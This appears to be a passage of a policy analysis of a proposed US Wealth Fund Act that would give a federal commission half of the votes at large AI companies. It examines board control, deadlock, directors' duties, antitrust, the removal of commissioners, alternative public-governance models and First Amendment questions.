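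The Wealth Fund Act requires half of every class of shares. Half of the public's 200 votes would come from its 10 founder shares. If the company gave the public only ordinary shares, the public would collect the same dividends but have about 35 per cent of the votes. It could still block a merger if the charter required two-thirds approval. It could not block an ordinary motion on its own, because the founder would need only 56 of the other 100 private votes for a majority.

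A 5 per cent stake, the size OpenAI reportedly discussed with the Trump administration, gives the public slightly less than 3 per cent of the votes, because the founder's shares carry many more votes each. Non-voting shares give it no votes, however many it holds. In this example, the choice of share class alone can change the public's share of the vote from zero to half without changing its income. In June 2026 Donald Trump described a voluntary, passive public stake without board seats or voting rights, according to Latitude Media.

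### Why exactly half blocks but does not command

Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies, including Anthropic. Unless a company's own rules differ, the candidates with the most votes win the seats, and a shareholder can cast its full number of votes for each seat. A bloc with 51 per cent of the votes cast can therefore fill the entire board and leave the other 49 per cent with no seats.

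Suppose eight seats are open, and the Fund and the private shareholders each nominate eight people. If everyone votes for their own side's nominees, all sixteen candidates get 200 votes and nobody wins. Under Delaware law, directors stay in office until someone replaces them, so the board from before the tax would stay. Most other resolutions need a majority of the votes present, and 200 of 400 is one vote short. The Fund could therefore block any motion put to shareholders, but it could not pass one if all the private shareholders voted against it.

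Low turnout among private shareholders would often break the tie in the Fund's favour. If the holders of eight ordinary shares did not vote, the Fund would have 200 of 392 votes, or 51 per cent, and could fill all eight seats. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19 per cent of the votes took part in its annual meeting in May 2026. If private shareholders turned out at that rate, and the Fund held half the votes and cast them all, it would cast 50 of every 96 votes.

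Under Delaware law, a merger, a charter change or the removal of a director between elections normally needs a majority of all outstanding votes, including those not cast. Mergers and charter changes also have to start with the board. A Fund with exactly half the votes could win an election when turnout is low, but it would need at least one private vote to remove the same directors early. That vote might not be hard to find, since it could come from the founder or from a pension fund that shared the Fund's worries about one decision.

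Buybacks would raise the Fund's share of both votes and equity. If the company bought and retired 10 of the 100 privately held ordinary shares, the Fund would have 200 of the remaining 390 votes, or 51.3 per cent. Sales by founders could also raise the Fund's share of the votes. At Meta and many other companies, a high-vote share generally becomes an ordinary share when sold. If the founder in the example sold one founder share on those terms, the total would fall by nine votes and the Fund would have 200 of 391, or 51.2 per cent. Private shareholders who wanted to preserve the balance would have to restrict buybacks, which companies routinely use to offset shares issued to employees.

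A charter can instead provide for cumulative voting, in which a shareholder may pile all its votes on a few candidates. If shareholders cast V votes to fill N seats, a bloc is certain of D seats when it has more than

V × D / (N + 1) votes.

Under cumulative voting, with 400 votes and eight seats, securing four seats takes 178 votes and securing five takes 223, so the Fund's 200 votes would secure exactly four. Few large companies use cumulative voting. The U.S. Senate text requires the Commission to seat as many representatives as the Fund's shares entitle it to, without fixing a number. Latitude Media describes this as equal representation on each board. That would be right under cumulative voting, but under the usual rules the Fund might get every seat or none.

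### When the two halves disagree

The most likely outcome is probably a bargain that gives each side four seats. A tied board vote fails, so the existing budget, chief executive and delegations of authority continue. A tie therefore favours whoever wants no change, normally the managers.

But an AI company has to keep expanding, and it needs its board to approve new share issues, loans and multi-year contracts for compute. Four opposed directors could hold up all of them. An established software firm might operate for years with a divided board, but a laboratory that raises tens of billions of dollars a year would have to negotiate within months. The power to block growth would therefore give the Fund much more leverage than the power to block other changes. In return for approval, the Fund could ask for something such as a delay to a product or a share of compute for universities.

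Under the Wealth Fund Act, the Fund could hold half of an AI company's board seats and still lose every vote if the company's charter let another director break ties. Delaware law allows this by letting a charter give one director extra votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive could break ties on its board before the company's stock-market listing. The Act overrides charter terms that would prevent a company from issuing the shares or stop the Fund's directors from pursuing public goals, but it has no provision on tie-breaks.

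When no such rule exists, either side can go to court. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, can appoint a custodian if the shareholders are too divided to replace directors whose terms have expired, or if a split on the board threatens the business with irreparable harm and the shareholders cannot end it. For example, in 2015 the court ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two co-founders had split it in half and then fought over it. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017, and one founder eventually bought out the other.

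The Act has no procedure for deadlock, so a dispute between a federal fund and the founders of an AI company might end up before a state judge, who probably could not force the sale of federally owned shares. The judge could more easily appoint a custodian with the power to break ties, but neither the voters nor the investors would have chosen the person making those decisions.

### Who chooses the directors today

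Founders hold most of the votes at Meta. The company had 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, so Class B made up less than 14 per cent of the shares but about 61 per cent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* presents a shareholder resolution that asked the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or another period it could justify.

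In 2026 a proposal on the same subject won 26.5 per cent of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast his 3.4 billion votes against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour. One director, John Elkann, won 82.7 per cent, but if Zuckerberg voted for him, about half of the other votes went against him. Meta elects all its directors every year, but dissatisfied shareholders cannot win these votes without Zuckerberg's support.

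Meta's board argues in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that this structure lets it focus on the long term. There is some evidence that such arrangements don't hurt investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that American technology companies that listed with several share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't establish that founder control caused the returns, because strong companies may find it easier to impose unequal votes on investors.

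If Meta issued the Fund enough new shares to hold half of each class, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 61 per cent to about 30. He could no longer elect a board alone, and even with the votes of every other private shareholder, he could only tie with the Fund. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the votes through ten-vote shares. Under the same arrangement, they would drop to a little over a quarter. Alphabet also has a non-voting class, so many of the Fund's shares would pay dividends but carry no votes.

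The Act would not quite produce either result, because it would first separate the AI business from the rest of the company. The founders could help design the new company's share classes, and the tax would copy whatever classes existed when it fell due. They could also secure control by contract, since Delaware law has expressly allowed companies since 2024 to give particular shareholders a contractual veto over the board's decisions. The Act takes half of the stock, but it would not obviously give the Fund a share of those contractual rights.

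When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the sole power to appoint the operating company's directors, and the power to remove them, although it held only about a quarter of the equity. Microsoft held slightly more but had no such power. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing but had not settled on a date. A listing would be an obvious time to revise these rights.

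The Act's effect on OpenAI would depend on where the Foundation gets its power to appoint directors. If that power comes with a special class of shares, the Fund would receive half of that class, and neither the Fund nor the Foundation could appoint a director without the other's agreement. If the charter or a contract gives the power to the Foundation by name, the Fund could own half of OpenAI and have no say in choosing its board.

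Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One a share | Yes |
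| N | Strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to Lichtenberg, the partners with non-voting shares include Amazon and Google, and Class F and Class T consist of a single share each. New share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days.

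The Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. It is meant to let them weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave. The public has no part in choosing the trustees, who elect their own successors.

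To hold half of each class, the Fund would need one new Class F share and one new Class T share. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1 per cent of the general votes equally, the Fund and the founders would have 25.05 per cent each. The Fund's half of Class A would add 24.95 per cent, giving it exactly half of the general votes. The Trust and the Fund would each have one vote on the Class T seats. If they disagreed, neither could elect or remove anyone, and the directors the Trust had already chosen would stay in office. The Act could therefore make most of Anthropic's board harder to dismiss in the short run.

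### What a director may put ahead of profit

A shareholder that places someone on a board cannot simply tell that person how to vote. Directors of a Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and all its shareholders. They must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must put the company's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever nominated them.

These duties leave directors considerable freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts seldom overturn an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A director could already justify a vote to delay a model for more safety tests by arguing that an accident would ruin the company. She would have more trouble defending the vote if she said the delay would cost shareholders a billion dollars and bring the company nothing. Directors also have less freedom when a company is up for sale,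 because they must then usually seek the best price.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Directors of either company can openly consider public safety, but this legal form doesn't prescribe how much weight they must give it, and those who give it very little would usually be within their rights too.

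The Wealth Fund Act would replace this discretion with a requirement that the Fund's directors advance the Commission's goals, which are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors who did so would count as meeting their duties even if their actions conflicted with the company's financial interests, and whatever the charter or state law provided. The goals don't include profit, and solvency is a much weaker requirement, since a company can pay its debts every year while earning almost nothing for its owners.

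Suppose closing an old data centre would save a company $300 million a year and eliminate 400 jobs. An ordinary director who wanted to keep it open would look for a benefit to the company, such as spare capacity or a better relationship with the state government. The Fund's directors could keep it open for the jobs alone, as long as the company could afford it. They might also have to weigh the electricity it wastes against the jobs it provides, because the bill does not rank its five goals.

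American Action Forum objects that shareholders would lose their usual protection, and that private directors who went along with the Fund's directors would also be immune from legal challenges. The text mostly supports this. It bars legal challenges to the Fund's directors, and to board actions under the clause, for advancing the public goals, though a shareholder could still sue over self-dealing or leaked secrets. The Forum also suspects that private directors would change their votes for fear of government retaliation. Reason claims that the Fund's directors could vote only in ways that advance the five goals. That is roughly right, but the goals are so broad that a director could justify most votes under at least one of them.

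That breadth also weakens the clause for the public. The bill protects the Fund's directors from lawsuits for pursuing public goals but gives citizens no way to sue them for neglecting those goals. The Commission that designated a director would judge whether she had kept a promise to protect jobs.

### One owner on every board

The Fund would own half of every large AI company, including direct competitors, so its interests would differ from those of an investor in only one of them. Suppose laboratory A could gain $10 million in profit by cutting its prices, while its rival B would lose $15 million as customers left. A's private shareholders would want the cut. The Fund would gain $5 million from its half of A and lose $7.5 million from its half of B, a net loss of $2.5 million. Citizens would benefit from the lower prices as customers and lose a little as owners, but an official who wanted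 to maximise the Fund's payout would count only the loss.

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies, and they disagree about how much harm it does. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that it had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but later studies of the same industry disputed the result. The asset managers in those studies held a few per cent of each airline and rarely proposed directors of their own. A fund with half of the votes and the right to seat as many directors as possible would have much more influence, so the weak evidence of harm from airlines is little reason to think such a fund would be harmless.

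The Act forbids the Commission to use its votes or governance rights in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct, or in any way that has that effect. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, because the Fund's directors would all have the same goals and would tend to vote alike. The Forum also overstates the law when it describes common ownership as generally illegal, since the big index-fund managers legally hold shares in most competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which the Forum cites, prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The Fund could send a different person to each board, but federal antitrust officials have argued that an investor who does this can still break the rule.

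Antitrust law might not bind the Fund. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not a "person" covered by the antitrust laws. By the same reasoning, the bill's own ban could be the main restraint on a fund within the Treasury. The bill sets no penalty for breaking that ban and names nobody to enforce it.

A strict reading of the ban would cause a different problem by preventing the Fund from slowing all the leading laboratories together, which is the strongest reason for the public to own part of each one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most slowing of frontier development unless the whole industry takes part, because a laboratory that slowed alone would lose ground to its rivals. The Fund's directors at each company could remove that fear by voting for the same pause. But a pause affects what the companies sell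 and when, so a shared pause would have the effect of coordinating competitive conduct, which the clause forbids.

The Commission could argue that a common safety test is not competitive conduct, and a court might agree if the test let each company release its model once it passed. A common release date would be much harder to defend. To let the Fund impose one, Congress would have to write an exception for safety, and the companies and the Commission would then argue over which agreements were really about safety. Without the exception, the public could not use its shares to end a race between the companies, even though it would own half of each.

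### What a new board inherits

Contracts the company has already signed would still bind it if the Fund elected a new board. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue.

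A new board that wanted Anthropic to use less compute could first let its short-term contracts run out. These accounted for $5.0 billion of its costs in the quarter, and Anthropic paid significantly more for that capacity than it would have under multi-year agreements. The long contracts would be harder to leave. Anthropic owes about $121.3 billion of the total to Google's cloud business, which could insist on payment or charge for a release. Google's Class N shares in Anthropic have no votes, but a contract of that size still gives it influence. Under the Wealth Fund Act, the Fund might also own half of the cloud business, and would then be on both sides of the negotiation.

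Leases work the same way. Meta's commitment to the first four-year terms at its Louisiana campus would survive a change of directors. Customer contracts would too, so a board that objected to one customer would have to find a breach, wait for the contract to end or pay damages.

Many corporate bonds protect lenders against new owners. If somebody acquires more than half of the votes and the company's credit rating falls as a result, the company must offer to buy the bonds back, typically at 101 per cent of face value. On $50 billion of such bonds, it would need up to $50.5 billion in cash at a time when new lenders would be wary. Holding exactly half of the votes would usually not trigger the clause, but the buyback of ten shares that took the Fund to 51 per cent in the worked example could. The Fund therefore has a reason to stop at half even if it could go further. Bank loans may have stricter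 terms, and a loan that forbids the company to sell certain assets or take on more debt would limit any board until the company had repaid it.

Staff can leave much faster than contracts expire. California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, voids nearly all agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A board that keeps the processors and the model weights still needs people who know how to train the next model, and unvested shares may be the main reason those people stay. If the tax halved the value of those shares, the Fund's directors might have to approve large pay rises to keep the engineers whose work they meant to redirect.

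A board can have the legal power to make a decision and still be unable to carry it through. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had full legal power to do so, and investors had no vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

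## Who would vote the public's shares

Under the Wealth Fund Act, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury would vote all the Fund's shares and choose the Fund's directors at each covered company. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, but only from lists drawn up by two congressional leaders.

### The seven commissioners

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for the chair, a labour representative, an AI specialist and someone representing public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the vice-chair, an expert in managing public funds and an expert in privacy. For the five specialist seats, the leaders would have to consult the chair and the senior minority member of a congressional committee. The minority party would have no other role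 in the lists. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the other party wouldn't get to pick the remaining three, so a leader could fill those seats with sympathetic independents.

The bill sets no deadline or minimum length for the lists. A leader who submitted only one name would in effect make the appointment, and a leader who submitted none would leave the seat empty.

Commissioners could not own shares in a covered company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. These rules reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also exclude most people who have recently helped to build a large model. The bill would pay commissioners by the day, at a rate equivalent to less than $200,000 a year, and cap staff pay slightly lower. Its drafters seem to have planned for a small part-time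 body, though it would have to find directors for possibly dozens of companies.

The commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger, so if all seven took office together, they would also leave together. The bill has no clause letting them stay until their successors take office. If the Senate were slow to confirm new commissioners, nobody could vote the Fund's half of the shares. A Delaware company normally cannot do business at a shareholders' meeting unless holders of a majority of the votes take part, and the private half would fall just short. Companies could avoid this problem by lowering the requirement in their bylaws.

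### How a citizen could change a vote

Suppose the commissioners helped to elect a director whom a citizen opposed. The citizen would learn of the vote within about three months, because the Commission must publish its votes at least quarterly. The record would show how the Commission voted at each company, but it would not have to include the reasons or the positions of individual commissioners, so she might not know which of the seven to blame.

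The bill also requires an annual report on what each commissioner did while serving on a company's board, but another clause forbids commissioners to serve on those boards. Read literally, the requirement would produce an empty report. The drafters presumably meant it to cover the Fund's representatives.

The bill gives a citizen no right to petition the Commission or sue it. American law already lets anyone ask a federal agency to make or change a rule, but a decision about how to vote shares is probably not a rule. A court would probably dismiss her lawsuit because she would have the same grievance as every other citizen. Congress could amend the law, but it could remove a commissioner only by impeachment.

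The director would face re-election in May 2031, and the same seven commissioners would cast the Fund's votes. Their terms would end in January 2035, so a new Commission could first vote at an annual meeting in May 2035, five years after the vote the citizen disliked. By then she could have voted in three congressional elections and one presidential election. She could not vote for the Speaker or the majority leader, because their colleagues choose them. If her side won the presidency and the Senate, it could fill the four seats drawn from the majority leader's lists and control the Commission.

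### Whether the president could dismiss commissioners

This timetable depends on commissioners keeping their jobs until their terms end. The bill would let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when Donald Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any of those faults. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the protection was unconstitutional. The ruling came eleven days after Senator Sanders introduced his bill.

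The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners. In the majority's view, the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them.

A body that votes shares does none of these things. The Court accepted that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power, and the Commission's defenders could argue that it is one of them because it would do only what any large shareholder may do. That argument would probably fail, because the Commission would sit inside the Treasury and use federal property to pursue goals that Congress had set. The Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back federal debt, is a loose historical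 parallel. The dissenting justices cited it as an early semi-independent agency, and the majority answered that the president could have removed any of its members from that work.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. Ballotpedia reports that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to leave in place an order keeping Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while she challenges her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes the exception to the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which the Court traces to the first national banks. A fund that holds AI shares has no comparable history.

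In earlier cases the Court struck out only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law standing. The Commission would therefore probably survive, but the president could dismiss its members at will. He would still need the Senate's consent to replace them. The lists might not survive, because according to the official summary of *Slaughter*, Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". He could also gain control without appointing anyone, by dismissing the four commissioners who opposed him. The bill does not specify a quorum, and it is unclear whether the remaining three could act for a body of seven.

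The ruling would shorten citizens' wait, because a new president could dismiss the commissioners in January 2033, two years before their terms ended. The majority regards this as the merit of its rule, since voters know whom to hold responsible and can vote that person out. But voters weigh many issues in a presidential election, and few would choose a candidate because of the Fund's vote for a director. Meanwhile, the president could direct the Fund's votes at every large AI company at any time during the term.

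Congress could still limit the president through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. If the Commission needed five votes to act, for example, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. A president could respond by dismissing the dissenters, but the Commission would then be unable to act. The law would therefore also need to say what happens to shares that nobody can vote. The Fund could copy the votes of the other shareholders or let citizens decide.

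### Directors whom the public appoints or elects

Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who campaigned for the U.S. Senate in 2026, supports Sanders's share transfer but would give the public control through board seats instead. *First, Do No Harm*, his campaign's AI plan, proposes that the public appoint or elect 50 per cent plus one of the directors at every company that builds the most advanced models. On a ten-seat board, the public would have six directors, enough to choose the chief executive. This majority would not depend on share classes, so the public would have it even at a company such as Anthropic, whose founders and trustees hold special voting rights.

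The plan does not specify who would appoint directors, who could vote in elections for them or how long they would serve. If the president appointed them, he would have more control than under the Wealth Fund Act. If the public elected them, each company would have its own national election, in which few voters would know the candidates and the company would have a strong incentive to fund the ones it preferred.

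Some evidence suggests that voters will use such elections. Several American states elect their utility regulators, and in November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two of theirs after a campaign about electricity bills. The regulators' decisions showed up in those voters' monthly bills, but most decisions at a chip designer would not.

An elected director would also have to count as an official of the company rather than a federal officer, because under the Constitution only the president, the courts or the heads of departments can appoint federal officers. For the same reason, Congress could not simply let voters elect the Commission.

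### Assemblies chosen by lot

One Project, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, prefers a lottery to elections. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* describes a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected cross-section of the public that hears from experts, deliberates with the help of trained facilitators and then sets binding goals and limits. A technical body would turn these into standards. One Project also wants the public to hold governing stakes in AI companies through institutions that no administration controls.

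An assembly could not consider every resolution at every company, but it could adopt a voting policy each year, such as opposing the re-election of directors at any company that released a model without outside safety tests. Professional staff would then apply the policy.

A larger random assembly reflects the public more reliably. If 55 per cent of the public favoured a policy, a random assembly of 100 people would contain a majority in favour about 82 per cent of the time. With 400 people the figure would be about 97 per cent. These figures apply before members deliberate, and the purpose of an assembly is to let them deliberate and possibly change their minds. Many people decline the invitation, so organisers also have to balance the group by age, region and education.

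One Project cites Ireland, where assemblies helped to break long deadlocks on marriage and abortion, and claims that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. The Irish assembly on abortion met over five weekends and made its recommendations in April 2017, but the referendum that changed the law came thirteen months later. One Project also calls the recommendations of France's climate convention binding, although the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly that voted the Fund's shares would have more direct power than the Irish or French assemblies. American courts might object because its members would be using federal authority without a federal appointment.

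Polling by Blue Rose Research, which One Project cites, found that 66 per cent of Americans support citizen panels that help to set AI rules, though "help" could mean much less than binding authority. Citizens could not dismiss the members of an assembly or penalise them once their work ended. But members would also have no donors to please and no campaign to finance.

### Letting each citizen vote

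The Fund could instead pass its votes through to individual citizens. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have tried something similar since 2022 with shares they hold for index fund investors. Individual investors mostly choose from a short menu of voting policies, such as following the board's recommendations. Only a small minority of the investors Vanguard invited joined its early trials. People who own shares directly do not vote much either. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found that American individuals vote about a third of the shares they own.

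If few citizens voted, the rule for unused votes would matter more than the votes citizens cast. Suppose the Fund holds 50 of a company's 100 votes, and private shareholders cast 46 of the other 50. A tenth of citizens vote, and they favour a safety proposal by 60 per cent to 40.

| Treatment of unused public votes | Public votes for | Public votes against | Private votes needed to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
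| Nobody casts them | 3 | 2 | 23 of 46 |
| The Fund casts them in the same proportions | 30 | 20 | 19 of 46 |
| The Fund casts all 50 for the winning side | 50 | 0 | None |

If nobody cast the unused votes, the public would own half of the company but have a tenth of the votes at the meeting. If the Fund cast all 50 votes for whichever side won among the citizens who voted, 6 per cent of citizens could decide the matter alone. Any organised group would then have reason to recruit that 6 per cent, and an AI company whose product millions of people use every day would be unusually well placed to do so.

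Delegation might reduce the problem. One Project includes it as a mechanism for decisions that must be made quickly. A citizen could assign her votes to a trade union, a consumer group or a safety organisation. If she disapproved of how it voted, she could reassign them within minutes, without waiting for an election, though she would control only a tiny fraction of the votes. Large delegates would in time become powerful themselves, so the law would have to require them to disclose their funding.

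### Whether the state would be a good owner

All of these arrangements would give the state, or a body it had created, partial control of AI companies. Dean Baker opposes the Wealth Fund Act mainly because Trump might be the one to use that control. In a passage Matt Bruenig quotes for the People's Policy Project, Baker accuses Trump of using government to enrich his family and to make private businesses suppress criticism, and asks why any progressive would give him more power. Baker had earlier proposed that the government hold non-voting shares, which is consistent with this objection. When a journalist asked about Trump's interest in public stakes, Senator Sanders himself replied that he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing (Common Dreams, 2026).

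Bruenig answers that the government owns no part of CBS, the broadcaster in Baker's example, and that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model without any public shareholding. He finds that Trump has interfered very little in the enterprises the government already owns. The most significant case he cites from the government's newer holdings under Trump is the use of a golden share to keep a steel plant open.

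These examples show that a president can coerce a private company, but ownership could still add to that power. Bruenig argues for ownership on the grounds that it gives the state finer control than regulation does and lets officials act at once, without waiting years for a statute or a rule. A president with bad intentions would value the same qualities. Ownership would also make some coercion harder to see, because directors who share the president's wishes don't need an order that the company could publish or challenge in court.

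Other critics worry that the state would be too lenient an owner. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that a government that profits from AI companies would relax regulations, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it is unsuitable. They cite Norway's oil holdings and American public pension funds as evidence. They propose instead that governments tax the companies and build their own models, so that the public's income and influence would not depend on the same shares.

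The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan is more concerned about citizens than officials. His article *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* warns that an annual payment would give people an "investor mentality" and lead them to want higher profits, even if those came from replacing workers. He adds that Congress can pay households without owning anything, so there is no financial reason to create this loyalty. Both articles suggest that AI companies like the idea because they expect to gain from it. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had privately proposed a government stake to officials well before the senator announced his plan, which fits that suspicion but does not prove it.

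A government could excuse a company from safety rules because it wanted the dividends, and in the same year press it to silence a critic. Because both failures can happen together, Bruenig's reply that critics accuse state owners of opposite faults does not answer either concern.

Several of these claims can be tested. To find out whether governments regulate companies less strictly after buying shares in them, researchers could compare inspections, fines and new rules before and after the purchase, using similar companies as a control. Sanders and Schneier present no such comparison. Their Norwegian example also confuses the country's wealth fund with its separate stake in the oil company Equinor. Countries that own no oil companies have been slow to act on the climate too.

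Researchers could test Baker's fear by comparing how often presidents intervened in companies where the government held shares and in similar companies where it did not. Bruenig counts only interventions in the first group, which was tiny before 2025. The comparison would also miss any pressure that never became public, which is probably the most important kind.

A survey could test Nolan's claim by telling a random half of its respondents that they would receive a yearly payment from AI profits, then asking everyone about regulation. An experiment in Israel gives the claim some support. Before the 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters financial assets to trade for several weeks, and found that this shifted votes towards parties that favoured the peace process. Those voters traded actively, however, so a yearly cheque might affect people less,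 and any effect might fade once the payment became routine.

R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* claims more broadly that failures rise with the degree of government ownership across dozens of countries. That correlation is hard to interpret, because governments often buy companies that are already failing. From the left, LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* argues that a state stake without any power to direct the company ends in corporate capture. If so, non-voting shares would ease Baker's concern but worsen the problem that worries Sanders and Schneier.

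### When the Constitution would bind an AI company

The First Amendment bars the government, but not private companies, from censoring speech. A private laboratory can therefore train its model to refuse to write insults, party propaganda or anything else the laboratory dislikes. If the law treated the laboratory as part of the government, users could challenge those refusals in court.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had refused to rent Michael Lebron a billboard because his display was political. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Court held that the First Amendment still applied to it. The Court ruled that a corporation is part of the government for this purpose if the government created it by a special law, did so to further governmental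 objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress could decide whether ordinary statutes covered Amtrak, but it could not exempt Amtrak from the Constitution.

At Amtrak, the power to appoint directors mattered more than ownership. Four private railroads held its common stock, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, while the president and the transportation secretary chose most of the board. In 2015 the Supreme Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, citing among other reasons the president's power to nominate and dismiss directors and Congress's supervision of the budget and routes, according to Railway Age's *Implications aplenty in Supreme Court Amtrak ruling*.

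OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fall outside this rule under the Wealth Fund Act, because private founders created both companies and half of the votes would not guarantee the Fund a majority of directors. A Gemini company that existed only because the Act had forced Google to create it would look more like Amtrak, especially if buybacks raised the Fund's share of the votes above half.

El-Sayed's plan comes closer still, because it would permanently reserve a majority of board seats for directors the public chose. Even then, a company could argue that the government had not created it. The *Lebron* decision does not settle what happens when the state takes over an existing company. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae had not become part of the government when a federal agency took control of it in the 2008 financial crisis, because the control was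 temporary. Sanders's Fund would hold its shares with no end date.

If a court did apply the First Amendment to a laboratory, the effect on its content rules would depend on whether its model's answers counted as the laboratory's own speech. A government may express its own opinions without giving equal space to opposing ones. If the answers were the laboratory's speech, a publicly controlled company could therefore train its model to praise the administration's health policy and decline to criticise it, and users would have little constitutional ground for complaint.

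A court might instead compare the model to advertising space on a city's buses, which other people use to say things. The city may exclude a whole subject from that space but may not exclude one side of an argument. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed an Ohio city to refuse all political advertising on its buses. On that reasoning, a model could refuse to write any campaign speeches, but could not refuse only one party's. Lebron eventually lost his case because an appeals court found that Amtrak could reserve the billboard for commercial advertising.

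Under the bus comparison, a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent would almost certainly survive a legal challenge, since the rule concerns danger and doesn't favor a viewpoint. A ban on demeaning language would be more vulnerable, because the Supreme Court has treated a government's objection to offensive speech as viewpoint discrimination. Rules against false claims about vaccines or elections would be vulnerable too, since American law protects many false statements. A model may explain a subject in its maker's chosen words and then draft a letter for the user to sign, so a court might have to apply different rules to two answers in one conversation. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what AI systems write, or whether the right belongs to the company or the reader.

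Other constitutional limits would apply. AI companies scan users' conversations for signs of crime and misuse. If a company were part of the government, that scanning might count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which usually requires a warrant. A user whose account the company closed might be entitled to a hearing.

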